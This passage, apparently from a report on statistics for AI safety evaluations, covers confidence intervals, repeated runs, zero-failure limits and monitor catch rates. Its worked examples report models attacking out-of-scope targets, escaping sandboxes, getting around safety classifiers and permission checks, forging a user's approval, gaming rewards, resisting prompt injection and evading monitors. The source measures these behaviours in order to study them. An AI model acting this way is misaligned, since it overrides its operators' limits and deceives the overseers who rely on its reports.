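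That is where the 6.9 points for 31 right answers out of 50 came from. For small tests and extreme scores, the Wilson interval is a safer choice than the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, a Meta paper on testing agents that operate a computer through its screen, recommend it for pass/fail results. They find that it contains the true value about as often as it should even with three runs. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the formulas are:

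centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

The interval extends one half-width either side of its centre. Since z² is close to 4, the centre is nearly the score the model would get with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. For 6 right out of 10, that shortcut gives 8 out of 14, or 57%. The exact centre is 57.2% and the half-width is 26.0 points, so the interval runs from 31% to 83%.

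| Items | Right answers | Standard error | Score ± 1.96 standard errors | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 15.5 points | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |
| 33 | 20 | 8.5 points | 44% to 77% | 44% to 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% | 50% to 69% |
| 500 | 300 | 2.2 points | 56% to 64% | 56% to 64% |

The row for 33 items matches the size of the private bioweapons test in Anthropic's Claude 4 report. It uses 20 right answers, or 60.6%, because no whole number out of 33 gives exactly 60%. That result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from below 50% to 75%. By 500 items, the two methods agree to the nearest percentage point.

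Miller points out that the formula with p(1 − p) tends to overstate the standard error when a test gives partial credit, and he found that the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 made the mistake of using it on such tests. A reader who has only the average score can still use the formula, but the interval will tend to be too wide.

These calculations assume that the items are unrelated and that the model attempted each one once. Many safety tests violate at least one of these assumptions.

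### What repeated runs add

Suppose a developer runs each of n items K times, scores each item by the share of runs the model passed, and averages those shares. Both the choice of items and the variation from run to run affect that average, and Miller's formula combines the two:

variance of the mean score = (variance between items + average variance within items / K) / n

The variance between items measures how far the items' true pass rates lie from their mean. The variance within an item is p(1 − p), where p is that item's true pass rate. Adding items reduces the uncertainty from both sources, but adding runs per item reduces only the uncertainty from variance within items.

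In a hypothetical 40-task benchmark, a model passes half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so its average is 50%. Each task's pass rate differs from that average by 0.4, so the variance between tasks is 0.4², or 0.16. The variance within each task is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. With one run per task, the variance of the mean is (0.16 + 0.09) / 40 = 0.00625, so the standard error, its square root, is 7.9 percentage points. Five runs per task divide the within-task variance by five, to 0.018. The variance of the mean is then (0.16 + 0.018) / 40 = 0.00445, and the standard error is 6.7 points.

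Running each task five times instead of once lowers the standard error by only 1.2 points. Even unlimited runs would leave it at 6.3 points, because the developer would still have only 40 tasks. If the developer wrote 120 more tasks of the same kind and ran all 160 once each, the standard error would fall to 4.0 points, with 160 runs instead of 200.

How much repeated runs help depends on the tasks. Miller works through a case in which the pass rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. He advises repeating until the variance within questions, divided by the number of runs per question, is small compared with the variance between questions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a tool, optstop, for making a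 similar decision during a test. AISI says optstop keeps running the parts of a test that are still uncertain and ends the others once their estimates have settled.

A reader who knows the overall score p, the number of items n and the number of runs K can put limits on the standard error without knowing how the variance splits. For pass/fail items, the two variances always add up to p(1 − p). The standard error is therefore at least √( p(1 − p) / nK ), which applies if every item is equally hard for the model, and at most √( p(1 − p) / n ), which applies if the model always passes some items and always fails the rest.

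Anthropic's cyber test of Claude Haiku 5.5 had 61 forbidden requests with 10 tries each. If the model had refused 90% of the 610 times, the standard error would be between 1.2 and 3.8 points, and the 95% interval would extend between 2.4 and 7.5 points either side. Treating the 610 responses as separate items gives the 2.4, which is right only if the model was equally likely to refuse every request. Some requests are surely easier to refuse than others, so the true figure is larger. Without results for each request, the cautious choice is to calculate as if each had been tried only once, which gives the 7.5.

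### Accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on the wider set

The standard errors of 7.9 and 6.7 points are calculated as if the 40 tasks were a sample from a larger population. If the reader cares only about those 40 tasks, their selection adds no uncertainty, and the variance between items drops out of the formula. The remaining variance is 0.09 / 40 with one run and 0.018 / 40 with five.

| What the score is meant to describe | One run per task | Five runs per task |
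|---|---|---|
| The wider set of tasks that the 40 stand for | 7.9 points | 6.7 points |
| These 40 tasks only | 4.7 points | 2.1 points |

NIST AI 800-3 (Keller et al.) calls these two targets generalized accuracy and benchmark accuracy. With five runs per task and an average accuracy of 50%, the 95% interval is about 46% to 54% for benchmark accuracy and about 37% to 63% for generalized accuracy. A developer could correctly report the narrower interval for the 40 tasks, but a regulator who took it as a measure of the model's skill at that kind of task would be badly overconfident.

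Intervals can also be too wide. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-3, describes an analysis of 22 models on three public benchmarks. The simple method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n. This gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, but the intervals are too wide for benchmark accuracy because they include variation from the choice of questions, which is fixed in that case. The analysis also found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A system card may therefore be right that a new model is safer than the old one on a fixed set of prompts without showing that it is safer on similar prompts.

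D'Oro and colleagues give an extreme example of the two accuracies differing. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a frontier model's successful attempts at computer tasks and wrote a script of about one megabyte that replayed them without reading the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that starts each task from the same state every time, the script passed 71.1% of the tasks and the model passed 70.6%. On DigiWorld, the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data, appearance and starting screen of 15 mobile apps, the script passed 6.9% and the model passed 45.7%.

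Repeating the script on OSWorld would have produced a high score with very little spread. That score would be accurate for OSWorld but nearly useless as a guide to general computer skill. Even the wider interval for generalized accuracy would not have shown this, because the formula assumes that the test items are a fair sample of the wider set. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) make the same assumption in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, a Microsoft paper, and note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. For a safety test, the card therefore needs to describe how the developer chose the items as well as how many there were.

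### Why one run per item cannot separate the two kinds of variance

In another hypothetical set of 40 tasks, the model passes each task exactly half the time. The average pass rate is again 50%, but the variance between items is now zero and the variance within items is 0.25. The total variance is the same as before.

With one run per task, each set gives a list of 40 passes and fails, roughly half and half. A task picked at random from either set has a 50% chance of a pass, so no analysis of the list can show which set produced it. This matters a lot for benchmark accuracy, where the standard error is 4.7 points for the set of easy and hard tasks and 7.9 points for the set of tasks with even odds. The standard error for generalized accuracy is 7.9 points for both sets.

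Running each task a second time distinguishes the two cases. In the set of easy and hard tasks, the model's two results on a task disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), or on about 7 of the 40 tasks. In the set of even tasks, they disagree half the time, or on about 20. The average variance within items is half the disagreement rate, which gives the correct values of 0.09 and 0.25. A developer who has run a test twice could let readers work out both kinds of standard error by publishing one extra number, the share of items on which the result changed.

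NIST's summary includes a real pair of tasks like this, from the public benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. One task is solving word problems about small tables of data, and the other is judging whether a logical argument is valid. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on both, so single runs would have given nearly the same variance, about 0.14 per item (0.83 × 0.17). But on the table problems, the models' results varied less between tries at the same question, and more from question to question, than on the logic problems.

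NIST's researchers got this split from a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. On the benchmark data, it gave similar scores for generalized accuracy with narrower intervals. It requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the researchers can check. Readers of a system card can't fit such a model without the results for individual questions, which cards rarely include.

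### Miller's recommendations and the problem of related questions

Miller published his paper from Anthropic in November 2024, and the company explained his five recommendations for a general audience in Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024). He asks developers to:

- compute the standard error of each score and print it next to the score, along with the number of questions;
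- adjust the standard error when questions come in related groups;
- reduce the variance within questions, for example by averaging several answers to each;
- compare models question by question, instead of comparing only their overall scores;
- calculate beforehand how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of a given size.

The last two concern comparisons and matter most when a developer claims that one model beats another.

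The advice on related questions is easy to overlook, but it can change a result more than any of the other advice. Several questions may concern the same passage, or a test may contain one question translated into many languages. A model that gets one question in such a group right is more likely to get the others right, so ten questions from one group provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The ordinary formula assumes the questions are independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

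Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. It starts with the ordinary variance and, for each pair of questions in the same group, adds the product of their differences from the average score, divided by n². If the answers within groups are unrelated, the products cancel out and the standard error stays the same. If the model always gets a whole group right or a whole group wrong, each group counts as a single question.

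"Adding Error Bars to Evals" measured how much related questions increase the standard error, using Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered standard error, which accounts for related questions, was 1.34 points, against 0.44 from the ordinary formula. That threefold increase means the test is only as precise as one with about a ninth as many unrelated questions. On MGSM, which has school mathematics problems in many languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

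A safety test might have 60 questions, five on each of 12 laboratory protocols, and a model might score 60%. The ordinary standard error is 6.3 points. If the model understood each protocol either fully or not at all, the test would have only 12 independent results, and the standard error would be 14.1 points. If answers about the same protocol had a correlation of 0.5, the variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times the ordinary one, where 4 is the number of other questions about the same protocol. The standard error would then be 11.0 points, and the 95% interval would extend about 21 points on either side of the score instead of 12.

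A reader can apply the same limits to real cards if the developer states the number of groups. OpenAI's test of faulty laboratory protocols has 108 questions, but a reader can't tell from that number whether several of them share a protocol. Seven academics supplied the results for Bio-Probe, which gives a rough lower limit of seven independent sources.

Repeated runs of one question are also a related group. Miller warns against pooling all n × K answers as if they were separate questions, and recommends averaging the runs for each question first. The standard deviation of those averages, divided by √n, gives the right standard error for the wider set of questions, so the two variances don't need to be estimated separately. According to Anthropic's summary, Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software, calculates this correctly, so developers who use it already have the number.

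He also gives two ways to reduce the variance within questions. One is to average several answers, as in the examples above. The other is to use the probability that the model assigned to the correct option as the score, which removes the run-to-run variation completely. This works only when the model answers immediately, without reasoning first, so it can't be used for agent tasks or questions that call for long reasoning.

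Some testers instead lower the temperature so that the model nearly always gives the same answer. Miller advises against this unless the tester wants to study the lower temperature itself. In one of his examples, a model's chances of answering each of a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, which raises the variance between questions to 1/4. Lowering the temperature therefore replaces variation that more runs could average away with variation that they can't reduce.

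Lowering the temperature can also shift the score. In another of Miller's examples, lowering it raises the expected score from 67% to 75% with no change in the model. Two identical runs at zero temperature may therefore look like strong evidence of precision while the uncertainty about the wider set of questions is as large as before, or larger.

### Run-to-run variation measured in agents in 2026

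Several papers from 2026 measure how much results vary from one run of an agent to the next.

Milletarì and Kundu first used a simulation in which they knew the right answer. They gave 20 tasks pass rates drawn evenly at random between 0% and 100% and simulated repeated runs of each. With 20 runs per task, the 400 results averaged 48.25%. The correct standard error for the wider population of tasks was 7.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 34% to 63%. Treating the 400 results as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value, and an interval of about 43% to 53%. As they added runs, the wrong standard error kept shrinking, while the correct one levelled off because there were still only 20 tasks.

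They then analysed Qwen-3.8-27b, an open model, on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of agent tasks in five business settings. Each setting has about 100 tasks, and the model attempted every task repeatedly. Its average pass rate ranged from 45.7% to 64.0% across the settings, with standard errors between 3.0 and 4.1 percentage points.

Those figures show how much of the uncertainty came from variation between runs. In banking support, with 104 tasks and a pass rate of 47.9%, a single run per task would have given a standard error of about 4.9 points, and the repeated runs reduced it to 3.0. In retail, with 98 tasks and a pass rate of 64.0%, they reduced it only from about 4.8 to 4.1. Run-to-run variation therefore made up more than 60% of the single-run variance in banking support and around 30% in retail. The shares differed even though the model, the software around it and the testing method were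 the same, so a reader can't apply the run-to-run variation from one section of a card to another.

Results on individual tasks are also noisy in the Microsoft data. Milletarì and Kundu compared the model before and after additional training on all 507 tasks. The measured pass rate changed on 417 of them, but only 164 of those changes were larger than chance would readily explain. Some cards describe a single striking task that the new model solved and the old one failed. This is weak evidence of a change if each model tried the task only once or twice. Milletarì and Kundu also cite Bjarnason and colleagues, who found that small reported improvements on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, can be comparable in size to the noise in the test.

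D'Oro and colleagues studied intervals for tests with several layers. DigiWorld's apps contain scenarios, each scenario has many configurations, and the agent may attempt each configuration several times. In their simulations, intervals that ignored this structure could have under-coverage rates above 50% on realistic benchmarks. They recommend a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the results with replacement at each level below the apps, recalculates the score each time and takes the interval from the spread of those scores. They don't redraw the apps because they chose the 15 apps deliberately, so their interval does not cover how the agent would do on other apps.

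For output that isn't simply a pass or a fail, *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) measures how much a model's written analysis changes when the input stays the same. The study gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer-support records and asked three questions, such as what the top customer complaints were, requesting ten runs of each. It then matched the themes in each pair of answers by meaning and calculated theme churn, which is 0 if all themes match and 1 if none do.

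The average churn was 0.765, meaning that two lists of five themes would have had about one theme in common. Churn fell to 0.104 when the model worked from a fixed set of categories attached to the records. It was 0.841 when ten parallel workers split the records without fixed categories. The model and the records stayed the same, so the difference came from the set-up around the model.

This study measures stability, not correctness, as Bagal and colleagues stress, so a system that repeats the same wrong answer every time would still count as stable. It also concerns customer feedback, which is far from most safety tests. Still, developers use AI models to read and summarise large numbers of transcripts in behavioural audits, and those analyses could vary in the same way. A card that gives the number of audited sessions but not how many times the developer repeated the analysis leaves out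 this source of variation.

Bagal and colleagues based their intervals on dropping or redrawing whole runs. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so the pairs are not 45 independent observations. On the largest set, which has 5,000 records, only three of the five runs requested per question with the raw model produced valid answers, and the researchers report that the interval there is necessarily wide.

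### What a percentage without a total hides

In September 2026 AISI published results on whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks on outside software that its target relies on). All the tests were simulated, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the number of runs.

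Percentages reported to a decimal place limit the possible number of runs. Fourteen out of 48 is 29.17%, and 3 out of 48 is 6.25%, so 48 runs for each model would produce both figures after rounding. So would 96, 144 and many larger totals. If each model had 48 runs, the 95% Wilson interval would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol.

AISI's own report points to a much larger test. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, for up to 500 runs per model. They report rates of 29% and 6% "of all samples". A total of 500 runs would fit the published 29.2% (146 runs) but not the 6.3%, so Sol's total was probably a little different. For example, 140 and 30 out of 480 would match both figures. The exact total is uncertain, but it is very likely in the hundreds.

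With about 500 independent runs, Astra's interval would be 25% to 33%. The runs were not fully independent, because each scenario was run five times. If all five runs of a scenario always ended the same way, the test would have only 100 independent results, and the interval would be 21% to 39%. The correct width is between these two, and both intervals are narrower than the one from 48 runs would be.

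The interval also leaves out some systematic errors. Souly and colleagues say that some runs hit their limit before the model could go further, so they treat the rates as lower bounds for the test. They also think Astra's awareness that it was in a simulation may have driven some of its behaviour, which would make the rate higher than in real use. An AI model generated the scenarios with guidance on what was likely to draw out the behaviour, so they represent difficult situations with opportunities to misbehave, and the 29% rate does not predict the rate in ordinary use.

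The report does give counts for part of the test. On ten scenarios chosen because they had produced the most misbehaviour in early testing, Astra took unsanctioned actions against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs (52%). After the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, the Wilson intervals are 39% to 65% and 3% to 19%. The 52% is not comparable with the 29%, because it comes only from these high-rate scenarios and counts a broader range of actions than completed attacks. Elsewhere, the report gives the share of runs on the same ten scenarios in which Astra asked for permission as 82%, which matches 41 out of 50.

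Even when the counts are exact, a rate depends on the unit counted. In its account of a security incident during its own cyber tests, AISI reports 19 cases of agents acting outside the test's limits, found in 10 of 122 runs. The rate per run is 10 out of 122, or 8%. Dividing 19 by 122 would give 16%, but the cases are not independent, because a model that has gone out of bounds once in a run may do it again.

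The same account gives enough detail to work out a rate for each model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Seventeen of the cases came from Mythos 5 and the other two from a single Sol run, so nine of the ten runs with cases were Mythos 5 runs. That is 9 out of 43, with an interval from 11% to 35%. The pooled figure of 10 of 122 doesn't show that the rate was about one in five for Mythos 5 and one in 35 for Sol.

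A total can also change because testers leave some runs out. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. An infrastructure fault unrelated to the model had cut the twelfth short, so excluding that run is reasonable. Excluding runs that stalled or ran out of budget would be harder to justify, because the model's own behaviour may have ended them early. A reader who sees "11 of 11" needs to know how many runs the testers started and why any are missing.

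## Results that show no failures or very few

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated office tasks where a second model had just refused permission for an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. A result with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate, and more runs make that limit lower.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails each try independently with probability p. The chance of no failures in n tries is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

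(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3 / n

When a test shows no failures in n tries, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no failures in 100 tries, the limit is about 3%, because a model that failed 3% of the time would still get through 100 tries without a failure about one time in 20. The actual failure rate could be much lower, or zero, because the limit is an upper bound rather than an estimate.

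The ordinary standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when there are few or no failures because it uses the observed failure rate as p in place of the true one. With no failures, the results don't vary, so the standard error is zero for any n, and 20 tries would seem to be as strong evidence as 20,000.

| Clean tries | Ordinary 95% interval | Rule of three | Exact limit | Failures per million uses at the 3/n limit |
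|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% to 0% | 15% | 13.9% | 150,000 |
| 100 | 0% to 0% | 3% | 2.95% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0% to 0% | 0.3% | 0.30% | 3,000 |

The rule of three puts the whole 5% chance of error on the high side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is about 3.7/n.

With one failure, the 3 becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3. The Astra card includes a test by AISI in which Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 2 of 500 simulated runs, after the testers had ruled out internet access more explicitly. The observed rate is 0.4%, and the upper limit is 6.3/500, or about 1.3%.

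A rate reported as 0.0% also needs the total number of runs beside it. In OpenAI's tests of office and browser tasks, Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without a policy telling it when to ask for approval, and 0.3% with the policy. It would be odd if the policy made the model more disruptive. A rate that rounds to 0.3% requires at least 286 runs, and if there was only one failure, there were at most 400 runs. If the 0.0% came from a similar number of runs, the upper limit on that rate would be between 0.75% and 1%, so the two results are compatible.

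### From a clean test to millions of uses

The expected number of failures in deployment is the failure rate times the number of uses. If a model fails on average once in 10,000 tries, a test of 1,000 tries will show no failures about 90% of the time, but ten million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million tries without a failure.

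Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give a more extreme case in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion real prompts would contain about a hundred.

For severe harms, the chance of at least one failure may matter more than the expected number. If each use fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a rate of one in 10,000, this is 63% after 10,000 uses and more than 99% after 50,000.

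### When test prompts differ from real use

These calculations assume that the test prompts are drawn independently from the same mix of situations that the model will meet in use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, gives three reasons why this assumption often fails: test sets may not cover the full range of uses, developers pick prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and models sometimes work out that they are being tested.

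Deliberately hard prompts make failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, warns that the error rates on its hardest safety prompts do not represent average traffic. Narrow test coverage, or a model recognizing that it is being tested, can make failures look rarer.

Results with no failures often come from related attempts. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments containing hidden malicious instructions, with 10 attempts in each. With the full safeguards on, no attack succeeded. If the 1,100 attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate would be 0.27%. If the 10 attempts in an environment always ended the same way, there would be only 110 independent results and the limit would be 2.7%. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so neither limit covers attacks designed for Fable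 5.1.

OpenAI acknowledges this problem in the Astra card. In one test, it gave models extremely difficult hacking challenges and planted an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure that they were not permitted to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI writes that the zero "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings", since the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges. Six days after release, it added a more general caveat that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The AISI test described in the card supports this caveat, since Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 simulated runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether internet access was allowed.

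### Failures that the grader or monitor misses

A count of failures includes only the ones that somebody, or some grading model, recognised. If a monitor catches a share s of the true failures and raises no false alarms, then

true rate = flagged rate / s

If a monitor catches half the failures, the estimated failure rate should be doubled, and if it catches a tenth, multiplied by ten. The same correction applies when the monitor finds no failures in n tries. The upper limit on the failure rate becomes 3/(n × s), where s is the share of failures the monitor catches. With 1,000 tries and a monitor that catches half the failures, the limit is 0.6% instead of 0.3%. False alarms inflate the estimate, so the flagged rate should first be multiplied by the share of flags that are genuine.

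OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra, and its monitor flagged 34 for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. That is 0.063%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.045% to 0.088%. If every flag was genuine and the monitor caught half the cases, the true rate would be 0.125%, which is outside the interval. None of the tasks received the most severe flag, which covers misbehaviour that is part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the rate of this misbehaviour is about one in 18,000 tasks, or one in 9,000 if the monitor catches half the cases.

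A developer can estimate s, the share of failures the monitor catches, by planting known failures and counting how many it flags. This estimate also has chance error. If the monitor catches 10 of 20 planted cases, the interval for s is 30% to 70%, so the correction factor, 1/s, could be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.3. Real failures may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

The Fable 5.1 card describes a failure that had gone unnoticed in an earlier model. An outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test.

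### The 99.99% figure for instruction-hierarchy attacks

In an OpenAI paper, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define the instruction hierarchy as the order in which a model should prioritize conflicting instructions from the system, the developer, the user and its tools. In the Astra card's test, the attacker is a user trying to override higher-priority instructions. OpenAI reports that Astra has "saturated robustness at 99.99%". A test is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement.

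The sentence does not say how many attacks there were. To interpret the percentage, a reader needs to know:

- how many attacks OpenAI ran. If the figure is a simple fraction of attacks, rounding implies at least 6,667. One success in 10,000 attacks would have an upper limit of 0.047%, nearly five times the reported rate, and 100 successes in a million would have a limit of about 0.012%.
- how different the attacks were from each other. OpenAI generated them with GPT-Red, its automated attacker, which may produce many variations on a few tricks. If 10,000 attacks used only 200 distinct tricks, even a perfect record would allow up to 1.5% of new tricks to work.
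- what share of successful attacks the grader recognises. If it is half, the robustness is 99.98%.

OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the score mainly measures resistance to the kind of attacker the model trained against. A different attacker can change the result greatly. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan ran two versions of its automated attacker on the same 40 coding scenarios. Against Opus 5 with reasoning on and the extra prompt-injection defences off, the older version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the newer, stronger one in 90.93%.

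The 0.01% failure rate is per attack, so a million attacks would yield about 100 successes. The number of attacks in deployment depends on how many people try and how often each retries.

### "Fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions"

Anthropic's figure comes from monitoring its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. Anthropic found that the model had worked around safety classifiers and broken permission checks to finish tasks. In one case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic reports such behaviour in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". A completion is one model response, and an agent produces many of them during a task.

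The card's account of the monitoring gives neither the number of cases nor the number of completions. A rate below 0.01% could mean one case in 11,000 completions or 900 in ten million. With one case in 11,000, the upper limit would be about 0.043%, more than four times the stated figure. Anthropic used the same phrase in the Opus 5 card and called the rate comparable to that of Mythos 5, but two rates below 0.01% can differ by a factor of ten or more.

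Completions in the same task are not independent, and they may be the wrong unit to count. If tasks averaged 100 completions and each case occurred in a different task, a rate of 0.01% of completions would mean that 1% of tasks had a case. A regulator interested in how often an agent oversteps its permission would want the rate per task.

"Monitored" can also cover less use than it suggests, and the share may differ between cards. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's monitors checked every response with extended reasoning from common agent software, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use and 0.02% of the rest. At 0.02%, monitors would check 200 of every million responses, and if they flagged none, the upper limit on the flagged rate for that traffic would be 1.5%. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and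 security efforts* reports that the company later extended the monitoring to most other internal agent use.

The description of the monitoring does not say what share of cases the monitor catches either. If it caught half of them, "fewer than 0.01%" would become "fewer than 0.02%". Anthropic says the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks without being detected, so a catch rate measured on an earlier model could be too high for this one.

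### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

In the same card, Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of test sessions, which it regards as an inherent limitation of behavioural tests. Researchers have tried several ways to learn more from small samples.

A prompt that doesn't cause bad behaviour on one try may still have a small chance of causing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers to the same prompt or by reading the probability the model assigns to a specific harmful output. They then convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plot the ten highest scores against their rarity on a logarithmic scale. The points tend to lie close to a straight line, which the researchers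 extend to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The value of −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the line holds, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The forecast is then 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 12.9% for the worst in 100,000, even though the test of 1,000 prompts might have produced no failures.

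Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so the misses could be very large. In 34% of cases the forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction. They drew the test prompts and the simulated deployment prompts from the same source, and did not study what happens when the two differ.

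Schwarzer and Niekum later found that this forecasting method can fail badly. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They point out that the method works only if the line stays straight well beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one kind is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other prompts. Their remedy is to retrain the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. This worked in their experiments, but because it changes the model, it can't correct the forecast for a model that has already been released.

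In importance sampling, testers draw answers from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by the original model's probability of producing it divided by the altered model's. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable estimates from 1,000 samples per prompt where plain sampling needed 10,000. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the method can break down if the altered model rarely produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce, because a few answers then get very large weights.

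*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, not an altered one, and keeps shifting computation towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in failure. The estimates take less computation, but when an estimate is for a fixed prompt, testers still need to know how often people send prompts like it.

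Williams and colleagues address that problem by taking real conversations with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message, having the new model write the next reply, and counting the failures. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across this and two earlier releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, which they forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better on most of the behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of 1.5 or more.

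Williams and colleagues still expected the method to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if its rate was at least about 0.003%, which is also the rule-of-three limit for 100,000 conversations with no failures. For known behaviours with no observed cases, they add half a failure to the count and one to the sample size so that they can still compare rates as ratios. This turns zero in 100,000 into 0.0005%, which is a sixth of the rule-of-three limit and can't serve as an upper limit. Their accuracy figures also don't measure what share of failures the grading model catches, because the same model judged the simulated and the real conversations, and any failure it consistently overlooks would be missing from both.

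## Sampling settings, attempts per task and the choice of figure to report

When testing a model, a developer sets the temperature, limits how long the model may reason, chooses the tools and the number of attempts, and picks one figure to report from the results. These decisions are not due to chance, but any of them can change the score of the same model, sometimes by more than a confidence interval would cover.

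When a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability, or that attacks on it rarely work, a low score supports release, so any choice that lowers the score makes the evidence look better than it is. For refusal rates, a high figure supports release, so any choice that raises it has the same effect.

| Choice | Usual effect on the score | What makes a model look safer than it is |
|---|---|---|
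| Temperature | Can move capability scores either way; a low setting makes repeated answers nearly identical | A low setting in refusal tests, because retries then expose few rare failures |
| Reasoning effort | More effort usually raises capability scores; misbehaviour can go either way | Low effort in capability tests |
| Token, time or step limit | A tight limit lowers capability scores and cuts long runs short | A tight limit |
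| Tools and agent software | Better tools raise capability scores; misbehaviour can go either way | Poor tools in capability tests |
| Answer format | Picking one option is easier than finding every correct one | A hard format; also an easy one that two models have both maxed out, which hides progress |
| Attempts per item | The chance of at least one success rises with each attempt | Few attempts |
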